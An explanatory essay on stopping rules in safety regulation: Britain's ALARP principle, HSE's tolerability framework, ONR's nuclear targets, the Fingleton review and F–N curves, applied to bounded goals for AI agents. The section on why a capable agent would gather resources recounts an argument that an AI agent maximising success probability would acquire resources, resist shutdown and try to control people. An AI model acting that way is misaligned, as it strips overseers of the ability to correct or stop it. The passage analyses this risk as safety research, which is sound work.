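# When to stop reducing risk: tolerable-risk thresholds, the ALARP principle and bounded safety goals for AI

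## Why minimising harm never finishes

A tolerable-risk threshold is a level of risk that a regulator, a company or a society agrees to live with for the benefits of a dangerous activity. It is one kind of stopping rule, which is a rule for deciding when someone has done enough towards an objective. Safety work needs stopping rules because it is almost always possible to reduce harm further. Under Britain's best-known rule, the ALARP principle, whoever controls a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop when the next reduction would cost too much for what it achieves. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has combined that principle with risk limits since the 1980s, first for nuclear power stations and later for work in general. People who write goals for AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions by themselves) now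 face the same problem, as do people who decide how much risk an AI developer may leave in place.

### Hazard, risk and expected loss

Regulators distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday speech treats as the same. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a hazard as anything capable of doing harm and the risk as how likely that harm is. A tank of solvent is a hazard however well its owner guards it, but the risk depends on the tank's condition, what is near it and who works there. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) adds that the harm must be of a specified kind, so a risk figure means little unless it is clear who would suffer what harm, and over what period. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the measures already taken.

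Regulators use two measures for the risk of death. Individual risk is the probability that a given source of danger kills a given person in a year. ONR normally calculates it for a hypothetical person, such as someone who lives at the boundary of a nuclear site. Societal risk is the risk of events that harm many people at once, and regulators state it as the frequency of accidents of a given size.

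Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its value. A 1 in 100 chance of losing £500 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of £5 million. The calculation lets an analyst compare very different dangers on one scale, but it hides how they differ. As ONR points out, a rare catastrophe and a frequent small accident can carry similar numerical risk, although the estimate for the catastrophe is usually based on far less experience.

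### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a company faces a 1 in 100 chance this year of a harm that it values at £500 million. Its engineers can keep proposing protective measures, each of which costs £1 million and cuts the remaining probability tenfold.

| Measures bought | Probability this year | Expected loss remaining | Saving from the latest measure | Spending plus expected loss |
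|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | £5,000,000 | – | £5,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | £500,000 | £4,500,000 | £1,500,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | £50,000 | £450,000 | £2,050,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | £5,000 | £45,000 | £3,005,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000,000 | £500 | £4,500 | £4,000,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000,000 | £50 | £450 | £5,000,050 |

An agent that weighs cost equally against benefit buys the first measure and stops. Only £500,000 of expected loss remains, so all the later measures together, however many there are, can save no more than half of what one of them costs. The agent therefore doesn't need to assess them one by one.

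An agent instructed to "minimise the probability of harm" buys the first measure, then the second, and keeps buying more. After the fifth, its spending plus its remaining expected loss is slightly more than the £5 million it would have faced by doing nothing. The agent is still following its instruction correctly, because it ranks options only by their probability of harm. For every option with probability *p*, there is another with probability *p*/10, and no option reaches zero, so there is no best option. The goal therefore never saturates, meaning that there is no point past which more effort stops improving the score.

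An owner can remove some hazards altogether, but other causes of harm remain. HSE's first suggestion for a flammable substance is not to store it. That eliminates only one cause of fatal fires, and an agent trying to prevent them still has wiring and arson to deal with. If the known measures run out, a minimiser with money left has a reason to look for new ones. It may eventually stop because it runs out of money or ideas, but neither reason reflects a judgement about how much safety is worth having.

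The later steps also rest on the least reliable estimates. HSE warns in its ALARP guidance for inspectors that uncertainty is generally greatest for less likely, more severe events. Nobody could check a probability of 1 in 10 million a year against the company's own records. By that stage the minimiser is certain to spend £1 million on a risk reduction that may be smaller than the error in the estimate.

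### What a minimiser leaves out

A ranking by probability of harm leaves out what each measure demands, most obviously money. HSE's inspectors count this "sacrifice" in money, time and trouble, a phrase from a 1949 court judgment. They include installation, operation and maintenance, the cost of a temporary shutdown, and lost output where, for instance, a new guard makes a machine less efficient.

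Lost benefits matter more, because they can include lives. In its 2001 document HSE put the individual risk of death from electricity at around one in a million a year, and added that electricity saves many more people than it kills, through light, heat and life-support machines. An official ordered to minimise deaths from electricity would do best to cut off the supply, which would prevent all electrocutions but cause more deaths overall.

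A measure can also move risk from one person to another. HSE's guidance for inspectors gives the example of a workshop that protects its workers by pumping harmful fumes outside, where the public breathes them. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, describes a site that keeps a dangerous substance in drums instead of a bulk tank. This lowers the risk to neighbours but raises it for the operators who must change the drums over. Where the same hazard threatens both groups, as with the fumes, HSE subtracts the added risk from the benefit of the measure. Where the measure creates a new hazard, HSE expects the company to control that hazard separately, and to drop the measure if the new risk, once controlled, would still exceed the old one. An agent that minimises harm to the workers alone leaves out the risks its measures impose on other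 people.

A broader instruction solves part of the problem. An agent told to minimise deaths of every kind must count deaths among neighbours, operators and patients on life support. But it would still ignore losses of money and time unless they led to deaths, and it would reach a point where it could stop no sooner than an agent with the narrower goal.

### Why a capable agent would gather resources and control

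A company's budget eventually limits its spending, but an AI agent that can enlarge its own budget lacks that limit. Nate Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrated this with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to direct advanced AI, asked his audience to imagine the broom as a program that picks whichever action leads to the highest expected score. The broom earns its score for a full cauldron and nothing extra for more water. But if it puts the probability of a full cauldron at 99.9 per cent and has resources to spare, it can always use them to raise that probability slightly. The cauldron might leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom fetches more water.

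Maximising the chance of success is the same as minimising the chance of failure. A 99.9 per cent chance of success is a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, so the broom lowers the second whenever it raises the first. Soares concludes that a bounded goal becomes open-ended once an agent maximises the probability of reaching it.

The agent also has an incentive to acquire resources, because more equipment and computing power allow more precautions. If it understands that being switched off could prevent it from finishing the task, it has an incentive to resist shutdown too. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a sufficiently capable system will seek resources and its own continued existence because they help with its assigned task, not because it values them for their own sake. Unlike the broom, an agent with the goal of preventing harm also has a motive to control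 what people do, because people cause accidents.

This argument holds only if the agent chooses its actions by expected score and can find such strategies. Defining the harm more narrowly, or capping the reward for success, would not be enough to make such an agent stop. The argument doesn't show that any particular AI system works this way.

### Maximising and satisficing

A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected value of its objective. A harm minimiser is a maximiser whose objective is the negative of harm. The best-known alternative to maximising came from the study of human choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the economists' assumption that people survey their options and take the best. He saw no evidence that anyone performs the necessary calculations in complex choices. He proposed a simpler procedure, in which a person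 divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines the options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. His example was a house seller who counts any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory. According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015), Simon named this "satisficing" in his next paper, combining "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set level.

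The seller would presumably prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon replied that offers often arrive in sequence, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In an appendix he worked out the ideal acceptance price for each day, which equals the price the seller can expect by waiting. To calculate it, the seller would need to know almost everything about future offers. Real sellers start high and adjust as offers come in. Simon called the level they set the "aspiration level", and suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

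That last feature suits safety badly, because a level that falls whenever it is hard to reach would be loosest for the dangers that are hardest to control. Simon's procedure also accepts an option only if every possible outcome is satisfactory, so no option passes while some chance of disaster remains. Dividing outcomes into good and bad and then maximising the chance of a good one does not help, because that is what the broom does. The set level has to apply to the probability of the harm, so that any option is acceptable if it keeps that probability below, say, 1 in 5,000.

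Reverdy and colleagues use two separate thresholds in a mathematical model of repeated choice, one for how good an option must be and one for how confident the agent must be that it is that good. An agent that must be certain it has found the best option has to keep testing the others indefinitely, but one that needs only a set probability of having found a near-best option can stop after a finite number of tests.

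None of this determines where to set the level. Simon's case for satisficing rests on limited knowledge and the time and resources that further search takes. The essay *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011) questions how far that reasoning extends, calling it obvious for choosing a restaurant, less so for choosing a university, and "perhaps flatly unpersuasive" where lives are at stake. The doubt is fair, because the burden of further search is a poor reason to give the family of someone who has died. A safety regulator needs different reasons, based on what people are entitled to and what further protection would take away from them.

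### Kinds of stopping rule

HSE found that regulators used three basic kinds of rule. A fixed limit caps the risk any individual may face, because everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. A cost test compares the benefit of each further measure with its cost. A technology standard requires the state of the art whatever the circumstances.

HSE thought that none of the three standards would do on its own. It objected that a technology standard would require a furniture workshop to be as clean as a medicines factory. Changing the figures in the earlier illustration shows the weaknesses of the other two. If the only rule were a fixed limit of 1 in 50 a year, the company would already meet it at 1 in 100, so it could lawfully decline a £1 million measure that saves £4.5 million. If the only rule were a cost test and each measure cost £6 million, the company would buy nothing, and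 everyone nearby would still face a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe every year. HSE objected to cost tests because they put no upper bound on risk.

The combination that HSE adopted, the tolerability of risk framework, has three regions:

- **Unacceptable.** Above the upper line, the limit of tolerability, HSE rules an activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity going.
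- **Tolerable.** Between the lines, people put up with the risk in return for the benefits, on condition that the operator assesses it properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it periodically.
- **Broadly acceptable.** Below the lower line, people regard the risk as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually press for more.

If the upper line were 1 in 200 (also an invented figure), the company in the illustration would have to buy its first measure even at £6 million, or close. The cost test would then apply to any further measures. HSE's version of the test favours safety, because a company may refuse a measure only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

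HSE deliberately uses the word "tolerable" to mean that society is willing to live with a risk for certain benefits, is confident that someone is controlling it properly, and accepts that some of the people exposed would never have agreed to it. The framework is still current. ONR restated it for the nuclear industry in 2024, and in June 2025 HSE said it was republishing the framework as web pages and did not intend to change the principles, while reviewing its separate ALARP guidelines for inspectors.

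The legal duty to take every reasonably practicable measure continues below the lower line, so a company with a very small risk and a very cheap remedy must still apply the remedy. A risk that was once ALARP may also stop being so, since a new technique or a fall in price can make a measure reasonably practicable when it wasn't the year before.

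## Setting the upper and lower risk limits

HSE first put figures on its two lines in 1988, following the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station proposed for the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the inquiry, recommended in his 1987 report that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public from nuclear power. HSE had published principles for assessing reactors since 1979, but officials had tended to leave discussion of the size of industrial risks to experts. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), many experts thought the numbers too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp. Others thought that people wanted to believe there was no risk, and that public discussion would only provoke objections. Layfield wanted public opinion to underlie the judgement of which risks were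 tolerable, and thought the public had too little information to make that judgement.

HSE published the first version of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in February 1988 and invited public comment. Only 24 organisations and individuals had responded by late July, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988). Michael Barnes QC's inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Hinkley Point in Somerset examined the document's figures closely, and HSE took account of its findings when it revised the document in 1992. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE extended the method to all risks covered by the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

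The 1992 document distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People are prepared to take an acceptable risk more or less as it is, but they still want a tolerable risk reduced where possible.

### The reasons for the three figures

HSE started from risks that people already run. The table sets its comparisons beside the figures it chose.

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's comparison | Use in the framework |
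|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend | – |
| 1 in 1,000 | High-risk jobs in industries such as mining | Limit of tolerability for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents | Limit of tolerability for the public |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at work in the safest parts of industry | Benchmark for new nuclear stations |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Gas fires and explosions at home | Broadly acceptable level |
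| 1 in 10,000,000 | Lightning | – |

HSE estimated that the highest risk substantial groups of workers ordinarily accept in any British industry was around 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers faced a higher risk. HSE therefore treated 1 in 1,000 a year as the most that any large category of workers should face for much of a working life. It admitted that gaps in the statistics made the risks of the most dangerous jobs hard to estimate.

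HSE set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the workers' figure. It gave little argument for the factor of ten, saying only that the maximum risk to a member of the public from a single hazardous plant clearly had to be at least ten times lower. The general reason is that people demand far more protection from risks that others impose on them than from risks they accept for a personal benefit such as pay. HSE noted that 1 in 10,000 was also the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. This comparison makes the limit easier to judge, but HSE did not use it to set the limit.

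The lower limit depends on how people behave. HSE thought that a risk of one in a million a year neither worries people nor changes their ordinary behaviour, provided there is some benefit and someone takes proper precautions, though it did not call such a risk negligible. A risk this small also adds very little to the other risks of life. A man of 20 in Britain then had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year, and an extra one in a million would have raised that chance by about a tenth of one per cent.

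These arguments support only an order of magnitude, and HSE described its numbers as broad estimates. The figure for workers is the most open to challenge. A roofer may take a dangerous job because no safer one is available, so the risks workers run are weak evidence of the risks they think fair. HSE also warned that people may view two risks of 1 in 1,000 differently, because dangers differ in how much people dread them and how much choice they have about facing them. But anyone who rejects the comparisons still has to choose a number, and comparisons with mining and driving at least show people what risk a regulator is asking them to tolerate.

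Barnes challenged two of the figures. He proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for people living near the new Hinkley Point station. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large plants in every industry, based on what people will tolerate. It adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because engineers could broadly achieve it in a new station.

Barnes also suggested that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends on which workers the company counts. Suppose 50 workers each face a risk of 1 in 500, twice the individual limit of 1 in 1,000. If the company also counts 950 office staff who face no risk, the average falls to 1 in 10,000, which meets Barnes's test without making anyone safer.

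### The American alternative

In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead started from the principle that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby. It set the threshold for "significant" at 0.1 per cent of the risk they already run. For an average person living within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the goals were roughly 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year.

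Both results are close to HSE's broadly acceptable level, although the two regulators reasoned differently. The American method avoids comparisons with particular jobs or activities, but its limit changes with the death rate, so if other accidents became twice as common, a reactor could become twice as dangerous and still meet the goal. HSE's figures don't change with the death rate, but the comparisons used to justify them can go out of date.

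The NRC's goals apply to an average person living near a plant, whereas HSE's limit applies to any individual member of the public. A plant could therefore meet the NRC's goals while a few neighbours faced a much higher risk. The NRC also wrote its goals as aims for its regulations as a whole, rather than as limits that each plant must prove it meets.

### Basic Safety Levels and Basic Safety Objectives

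ONR turns the British framework into nine numerical targets for nuclear sites. Each has a Basic Safety Level, which separates unacceptable from tolerable risk, and a Basic Safety Objective, which separates tolerable from broadly acceptable risk. For the annual risk that an accident at the site kills a given person outside it, the level is 1 in 10,000 and the objective is 1 in a million. A separate target covers accidents that could kill 100 people or more.

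Some of the targets are doses of radiation, so they require a conversion from risk to dose. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose adds to the chance of fatal cancer in proportion to its size, however small it is. The model puts the added risk of death at 5 per cent per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. The economist John Fingleton, who led a taskforce on nuclear regulation for the British government, traces the calculation behind ONR's public objective. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, starts from the broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year and divides it by the risk per sievert:

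0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year

ONR uses this as its objective for anyone outside a nuclear site during normal operation. Multiplying any other dose by 5 per cent per sievert gives the corresponding risk.

| Yearly dose | What the figure is used for | Implied risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv | Legal limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 mSv | Legal limit for the public; ONR's objective for employees who work with radiation | 1 in 20,000 |
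| 0.3 mSv | Highest recommended planning dose for the public from one source | About 1 in 67,000 |
| 0.1 mSv | ONR's objective for other employees on the site | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.02 mSv | ONR's objective for people off the site | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The legal limit for workers equals HSE's limit of tolerability, and the legal limit for the public is half HSE's 1 in 10,000. But only one of the three objectives in the table equals one in a million. The objective for employees who work with radiation allows 50 times that risk, so the risk at ONR's lower line depends on who is exposed.

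The conversion also assumes that the model holds at very low doses and that a death from cancer decades later counts the same as a sudden death in an accident. Some critics believe there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose system uses the model, acknowledges that effects at low doses are uncertain. Britain and the ICRP still regard the model as the best tool available. HSE estimated in 1992 that a radiation death typically shortens life by about 15 years and an accidental death by about 35, and suggested that analysts could weight the radiation death by 15/35, or about 0.43. That weighting would raise the objective from 0.02 mSv to about 0.047 mSv.

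### Is 0.02 millisieverts too strict?

Fingleton considers the public objective far too low. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, 135 times the objective, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. He argues that such a strict target raises the cost of designing, building, running and dismantling nuclear plants without meaningful benefit to health.

The comparison with the average dose is weaker than it looks. By the same conversion, 2.7 mSv a year carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, and a single power station that imposed this risk would exceed the limit of tolerability. Such a dose from a power station would not be trivial just because people cannot avoid most natural radiation. Any threshold for a trivial addition to a risk will be a small fraction of that risk, and the NRC chose 0.1 per cent deliberately.

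HSE's own test of whether a risk changes ordinary behaviour gives Fingleton a better argument. A transatlantic flight exposes each passenger to about 0.08 mSv, as much as four years at the objective of 0.02 mSv a year. People in Cornwall receive an average of 8.3 mSv a year because of naturally occurring radon gas. Few people refuse to fly or move to Cornwall because of the radiation, which suggests that it only affects behaviour at levels well above the objective. The argument is not conclusive, because passengers choose to fly, whereas people living near a nuclear site may have had no say in its construction.

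He also points out that the ICRP and the UK Health Security Agency recommend a "dose constraint" of no more than 0.3 mSv a year for the public from a single planned source, and that operators in Canada and Japan typically use between 0.1 and 0.3 mSv. But a dose constraint is a ceiling for planning, and operators must still reduce doses below it where they reasonably can. ONR's objective is the point at which ONR normally stops asking for reductions, so one would expect it to be lower than a dose constraint.

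Fingleton replies that companies and inspectors treat the objectives as targets. He blames their name and ONR's statement that they reflect modern standards and expectations. If he is right, ONR's lower line has become a second limit in practice. A higher figure would then make the mistake less costly, but companies could still treat the new figure as a requirement. ONR would also have to make clear in individual cases that, as its policy already allows, a company may stop while the risk is still above the objective if reducing it further is not reasonably practicable.

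### What happens at each line

A facility that exceeds an upper limit can sometimes keep operating. Two of the Basic Safety Levels, the dose limits of 20 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public, are law, and a company that breaks them must take measures to comply again. The other levels are policy. A site that exceeds one becomes a priority for ONR, which considers shutting the facility down or restricting its work. ONR allows operation to continue only if the company can show that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk in the short term, and it then expects a plan to bring the risk down as soon as reasonably practicable. ONR makes this exception partly because stopping work does not remove some dangers, such as those from a store full of hazardous radioactive material.

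Below the lower line, ONR checks that the company's estimate of the risk is justified and otherwise directs its inspectors towards larger risks. The company is still legally required to do what is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk, because the 1974 Act sets no minimum level of risk for that duty. HSE and ONR created the lines as policy, and a regulator's policy on how to use its staff cannot override an Act of Parliament.

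Conversely, a company whose risk is above the objective may lawfully stop reducing it if every further measure fails the cost test. ONR uses the objective to decide when to stop examining a safety case, but the objective does not determine whether the company has done enough.

### Who should draw the lines

In Recommendation 6, Fingleton proposes that the government define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, taking account of society's demand for nuclear energy, decommissioning and defence. Ministers would then direct ONR and the Environment Agency to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there are "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". Most companies could therefore stop reducing risk once it reached this lower limit.

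Fingleton argues that ministers should set the limits because they express how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear activity, and that regulators set them only because governments had failed to. HSE took a similar view in 1992, when it wrote that Parliament and the public, not the regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. An elected government, which voters can remove, has a better claim to make that judgement than a panel of engineers.

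The proposal's weakness is that it assigns the work to the departments responsible for energy, defence, and work and pensions. The energy department promotes nuclear power and the Ministry of Defence is responsible for the nuclear deterrent, so both would gain from a looser standard. Elsewhere in the review, Fingleton notes concerns about ONR's independence if it reported to a department that promotes nuclear technology, and he does not recommend moving it. Those concerns apply at least as strongly if such a department writes the standard ONR must follow. A legal commentary on the reforms, 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?*, identifies a tension between strategic direction and regulatory independence that regulators, ministers and possibly courts will have to resolve. A published draft and a vote in Parliament would be closer to what Layfield wanted than a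 direction from ministers.

### Whether benefits should count

The idea of tolerability includes benefits, but the ALARP test largely leaves them out. ONR considers wider matters, such as government policy, only when it decides what to do about a company that has failed the test.

Fingleton argues that this omits a large part of what is at stake. Each year, one reactor at Hinkley Point C, now under construction, could generate about 12 terawatt hours of electricity and prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions from gas. Burning gas also damages health. A safety requirement that delays a reactor can therefore cause harm elsewhere, which neither the company nor the regulator counts. He accepts that regulators cannot weigh such effects in individual decisions, but wants the government to consider them when it sets the limits.

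This is a good argument for raising the lower line, which determines how much effort goes into very small risks. If that effort delays something valuable, the delay counts against it. The argument works poorly for the upper line, which exists to stop society from imposing too much risk on a few people. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers people nearby while people further away share the benefits. If the upper line rose with the benefits, the people living below the most useful dam would have the least protection.

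The ICRP considers benefits separately from individual dose limits. Its system first requires any practice involving radiation to produce a net benefit. It then requires doses to be as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. Finally, it sets dose limits for individuals. A regulator who follows this order can count a power station's benefits when deciding whether to allow it, without raising the limit for the people who live beside it.

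### Whether the lower line should be a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a fixed level at which a risk automatically counts as ALARP. Fingleton considered recommending one based on dose, but chose a presumption that the risk is ALARP, which strong reasons could overturn. Either rule would make it clearer when a company can stop reducing risk. At present, a company whose risk is below the objective may hear nothing more from inspectors and still not know whether it has done enough, so a cautious company has a reason to keep spending.

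The most obvious objection to a safe harbour is that a company could refuse a measure that costs almost nothing. A limit on individual risk also does not depend on how many people face the risk. If each person's risk of death is one in a million a year, one death is expected every 1,000 years among 1,000 people, and ten deaths a year among 10 million. A measure that would be wasteful for the smaller group could be well worth its cost for the larger one, but a safe harbour based on individual risk would excuse the company from taking it in either case.

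A safe harbour would also give a company whose estimate was slightly above the line a strong incentive to revise its assumptions until the estimate fell below it. Estimates for rare accidents are so uncertain that an inspector would often find it hard to prove the company wrong.

The government could meet some of these objections to Fingleton's presumption by stating that a very cheap measure, a large exposed population or an unreliable estimate counts as a strong reason to go further. Recommendation 6 does not define this exception. It also relies on directions to the regulators. A direction could stop ONR from pressing for more, but on its face it would not change the company's duty under the 1974 Act. Parliament would probably have to change the Act to give companies certainty.

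### The government's answer

Ministers accepted the principle of all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations, but they chose a more cautious way to carry out Recommendation 6. The UK government's formal response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), agrees that the 0.02 mSv objective is overly conservative. The government promised that an independent expert panel would define the framework's terms for the nuclear sector by June 2026, instead of immediately directing ONR to adopt a presumption. It expected the regulators to consider the panel's advice, implement it as appropriate and publish revised guidance in December 2026. It also reserved the right to take further action if the result fell short of the recommendation's aim.

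The government ruled out changes to the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and HSE's framework itself. This leaves little room to raise the objective, because at the model's 5 per cent per sievert, a risk of one in a million corresponds to 0.02 mSv. To set a higher dose, the panel would have to either call a greater risk broadly acceptable for nuclear sites or stop deriving the objective from a risk of death. If it chose 0.3 mSv, to match the highest recommended dose constraint, the implied risk would be about 1 in 67,000, which is higher than the 1 in 100,000 that HSE adopted as its benchmark for new nuclear stations after the Hinkley Point inquiry. An objective of 0.1 mSv would imply a risk of 1 in 200,000, which is half the benchmark but five times what HSE called broadly acceptable.

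## Deciding what the limit covers: one act, one source or the total

A limit of one in a million is incomplete until someone specifies what it covers. It might apply to one valve, one factory or everything a company does, to one person or a whole country, and to a day, a year or a lifetime. Depending on these choices, the same number can be a strict limit or barely restrict anything.

A hypothetical chemical works exposes its nearest neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year, ten times HSE's broadly acceptable level of one in a million. The company divides its safety assessment into twenty parts, one for each tank or pipeline, each carrying an equal risk of 1 in 2 million. If the company compares each part with the broadly acceptable level separately, all twenty pass, although the neighbour is in as much danger as before. Applying the level to the whole works prevents this, but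 it still doesn't limit the combined risk from several works, and someone who lives beside three such works faces three times the risk.

If each person in a country of 60 million has a one in a million risk of death each year, the expected number of deaths is 60 a year. That could mean that 60 people die separately each year, or that there is a one in a million chance each year of a single event that kills everyone. Individual risk and expected deaths are the same in both cases, so a regulator who cares about the difference needs another measure.

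Risks also add up over time. A worker who spends 50 years at HSE's limit of tolerability, 1 in 1,000 a year, has about a 1 in 20 chance of dying from the work (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). HSE uses "one in a million" to mean a yearly risk, whereas some philosophers use it to mean a lifetime risk. A yearly risk of one in a million comes to about 1 in 12,500 over 80 years.

For an AI system, the natural unit for a limit is often a single action, but the total risk grows very quickly as actions accumulate. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm per action, which takes a billion actions a year, will cause 1,000 expected harms a year. A developer who tested it on 100,000 actions would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no harm. Copies of one model can share a flaw, so many of the harms could come at once, although this dependence doesn't change the expected total. Repetition also weakens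 the protection offered by a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of actions.

### Societal risk and the F–N curve

Regulators use an F–N curve to show how often a site could cause accidents of different sizes. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The curve never rises from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 50.

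Suppose a site has three possible accidents. One would kill 5 people and has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, another would kill 60 at 1 in 10,000, and a third would kill 200 at 1 in 50,000. To find F for 50 or more deaths, an analyst adds the frequencies of the two larger accidents, which gives about 1 in 8,300 a year.

HSE's 2001 framework treats an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's since-withdrawn guidance for inspectors assessing sites covered by the regulations on major accident hazards, extended this limit to accidents of other sizes. It used a line with a slope of −1, so an accident that kills ten times as many people had to be ten times as rare. The guide value that the Netherlands long used for hazardous sites started at 1 in 100,000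 a year for ten deaths or more and had a slope of −2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people had to be a hundred times as rare.

| Deaths (N or more) | The imaginary site | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | About 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 200 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40 million |

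At every accident size, the site meets the British line but exceeds the Dutch one. The Dutch line is 100 times stricter at ten deaths and 1,000 times stricter at 100 deaths, so the difference in slope matters more as accidents get larger.

Adding up F for every value of N on an F–N curve gives the expected number of deaths a year, which HSE calls potential loss of life. An accident that kills five people is included in F for every N from 1 to 5, so it counts five times. The total is 0.015 deaths a year for the imaginary site, and about 0.075 for a site exactly on the British line whose worst accident would kill 1,000 people. HSE's guidance put the upper boundary at 75,000, which matches the second figure if HSE counted in millionths of a death. It put the lower boundary at 520, so the imaginary site, at 15,000 on the same scale, falls between the two.

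### What aversion to large accidents assumes

Under a line as steep as the Dutch one, a single accident with 100 deaths counts as worse than 100 accidents with one death each. This may be justified, because a large accident can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a community. HSE's guidance lists public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator as further parts of what it calls "societal concern".

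But a steep line can also rule out one site while accepting another with more expected deaths. A site with a 1 in 5 million yearly chance of killing 100 people breaks the Dutch line, while one with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing ten people just meets it, even though the second has five times as many expected deaths. A person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies in a crowd, so any extra weight on large accidents has to be justified by harms other than the deaths themselves. Estimating those harms directly would be clearer than building them into the slope of a line. HSE moved in this direction when it told inspectors that research had questioned giving explicit extra weight to large accidents, and that potential loss of life should guide their judgements instead.

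Expected deaths are not enough either. A regulator who used only this measure would treat 60 scattered deaths a year the same as a one in a million chance of losing the whole country, even though the scattered deaths would leave survivors who could rebuild. A low total also does not show that everyone is adequately protected, so HSE accepted good practice as sufficient only if the societal risk was broadly acceptable and no person or group faced a relatively high risk that was not ALARP.

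HSE applied its societal limit less firmly than its individual ones. It called risks above the limit "uncomfortably high", but its guidance was that inspectors should not enforce reductions in risks that were a concern only because many people were exposed. HSE expected companies to make cheap or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily, and they might do more when they replaced old plant.

The criterion applies to each site separately. If a country had 1,000 sites exactly at the British limit, it could expect an accident that killed 50 or more people every five years. Each operator could show that its site met the criterion, and none would be responsible for the national total.

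### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would avoid much of this arithmetic by applying the de minimis principle, which leaves sufficiently small probabilities out of decisions altogether. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) explains how this differs from a tolerability limit. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine is worth it, but has still considered the risk. Someone who treats a risk as de minimis excludes it before weighing the options. HSE's broadly acceptable level is not a de minimis threshold in this strict sense, because the legal duty continues below it.

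The best argument for the principle comes from gambles in which counting every possibility seems to lead to ruin. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds £1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. An agent that maximised expected money would pay any price to play, and half the time it would win £2. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward later. If the chance that the stranger is honest is *p*, the deal looks attractive whenever the promised reward is worth more than the wallet's value divided by *p*, however small *p* is.

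Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that people who maximize expected utility will very probably end up poor and close to death when they didn't need to. He would instead discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever is at stake. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it for the St Petersburg game.

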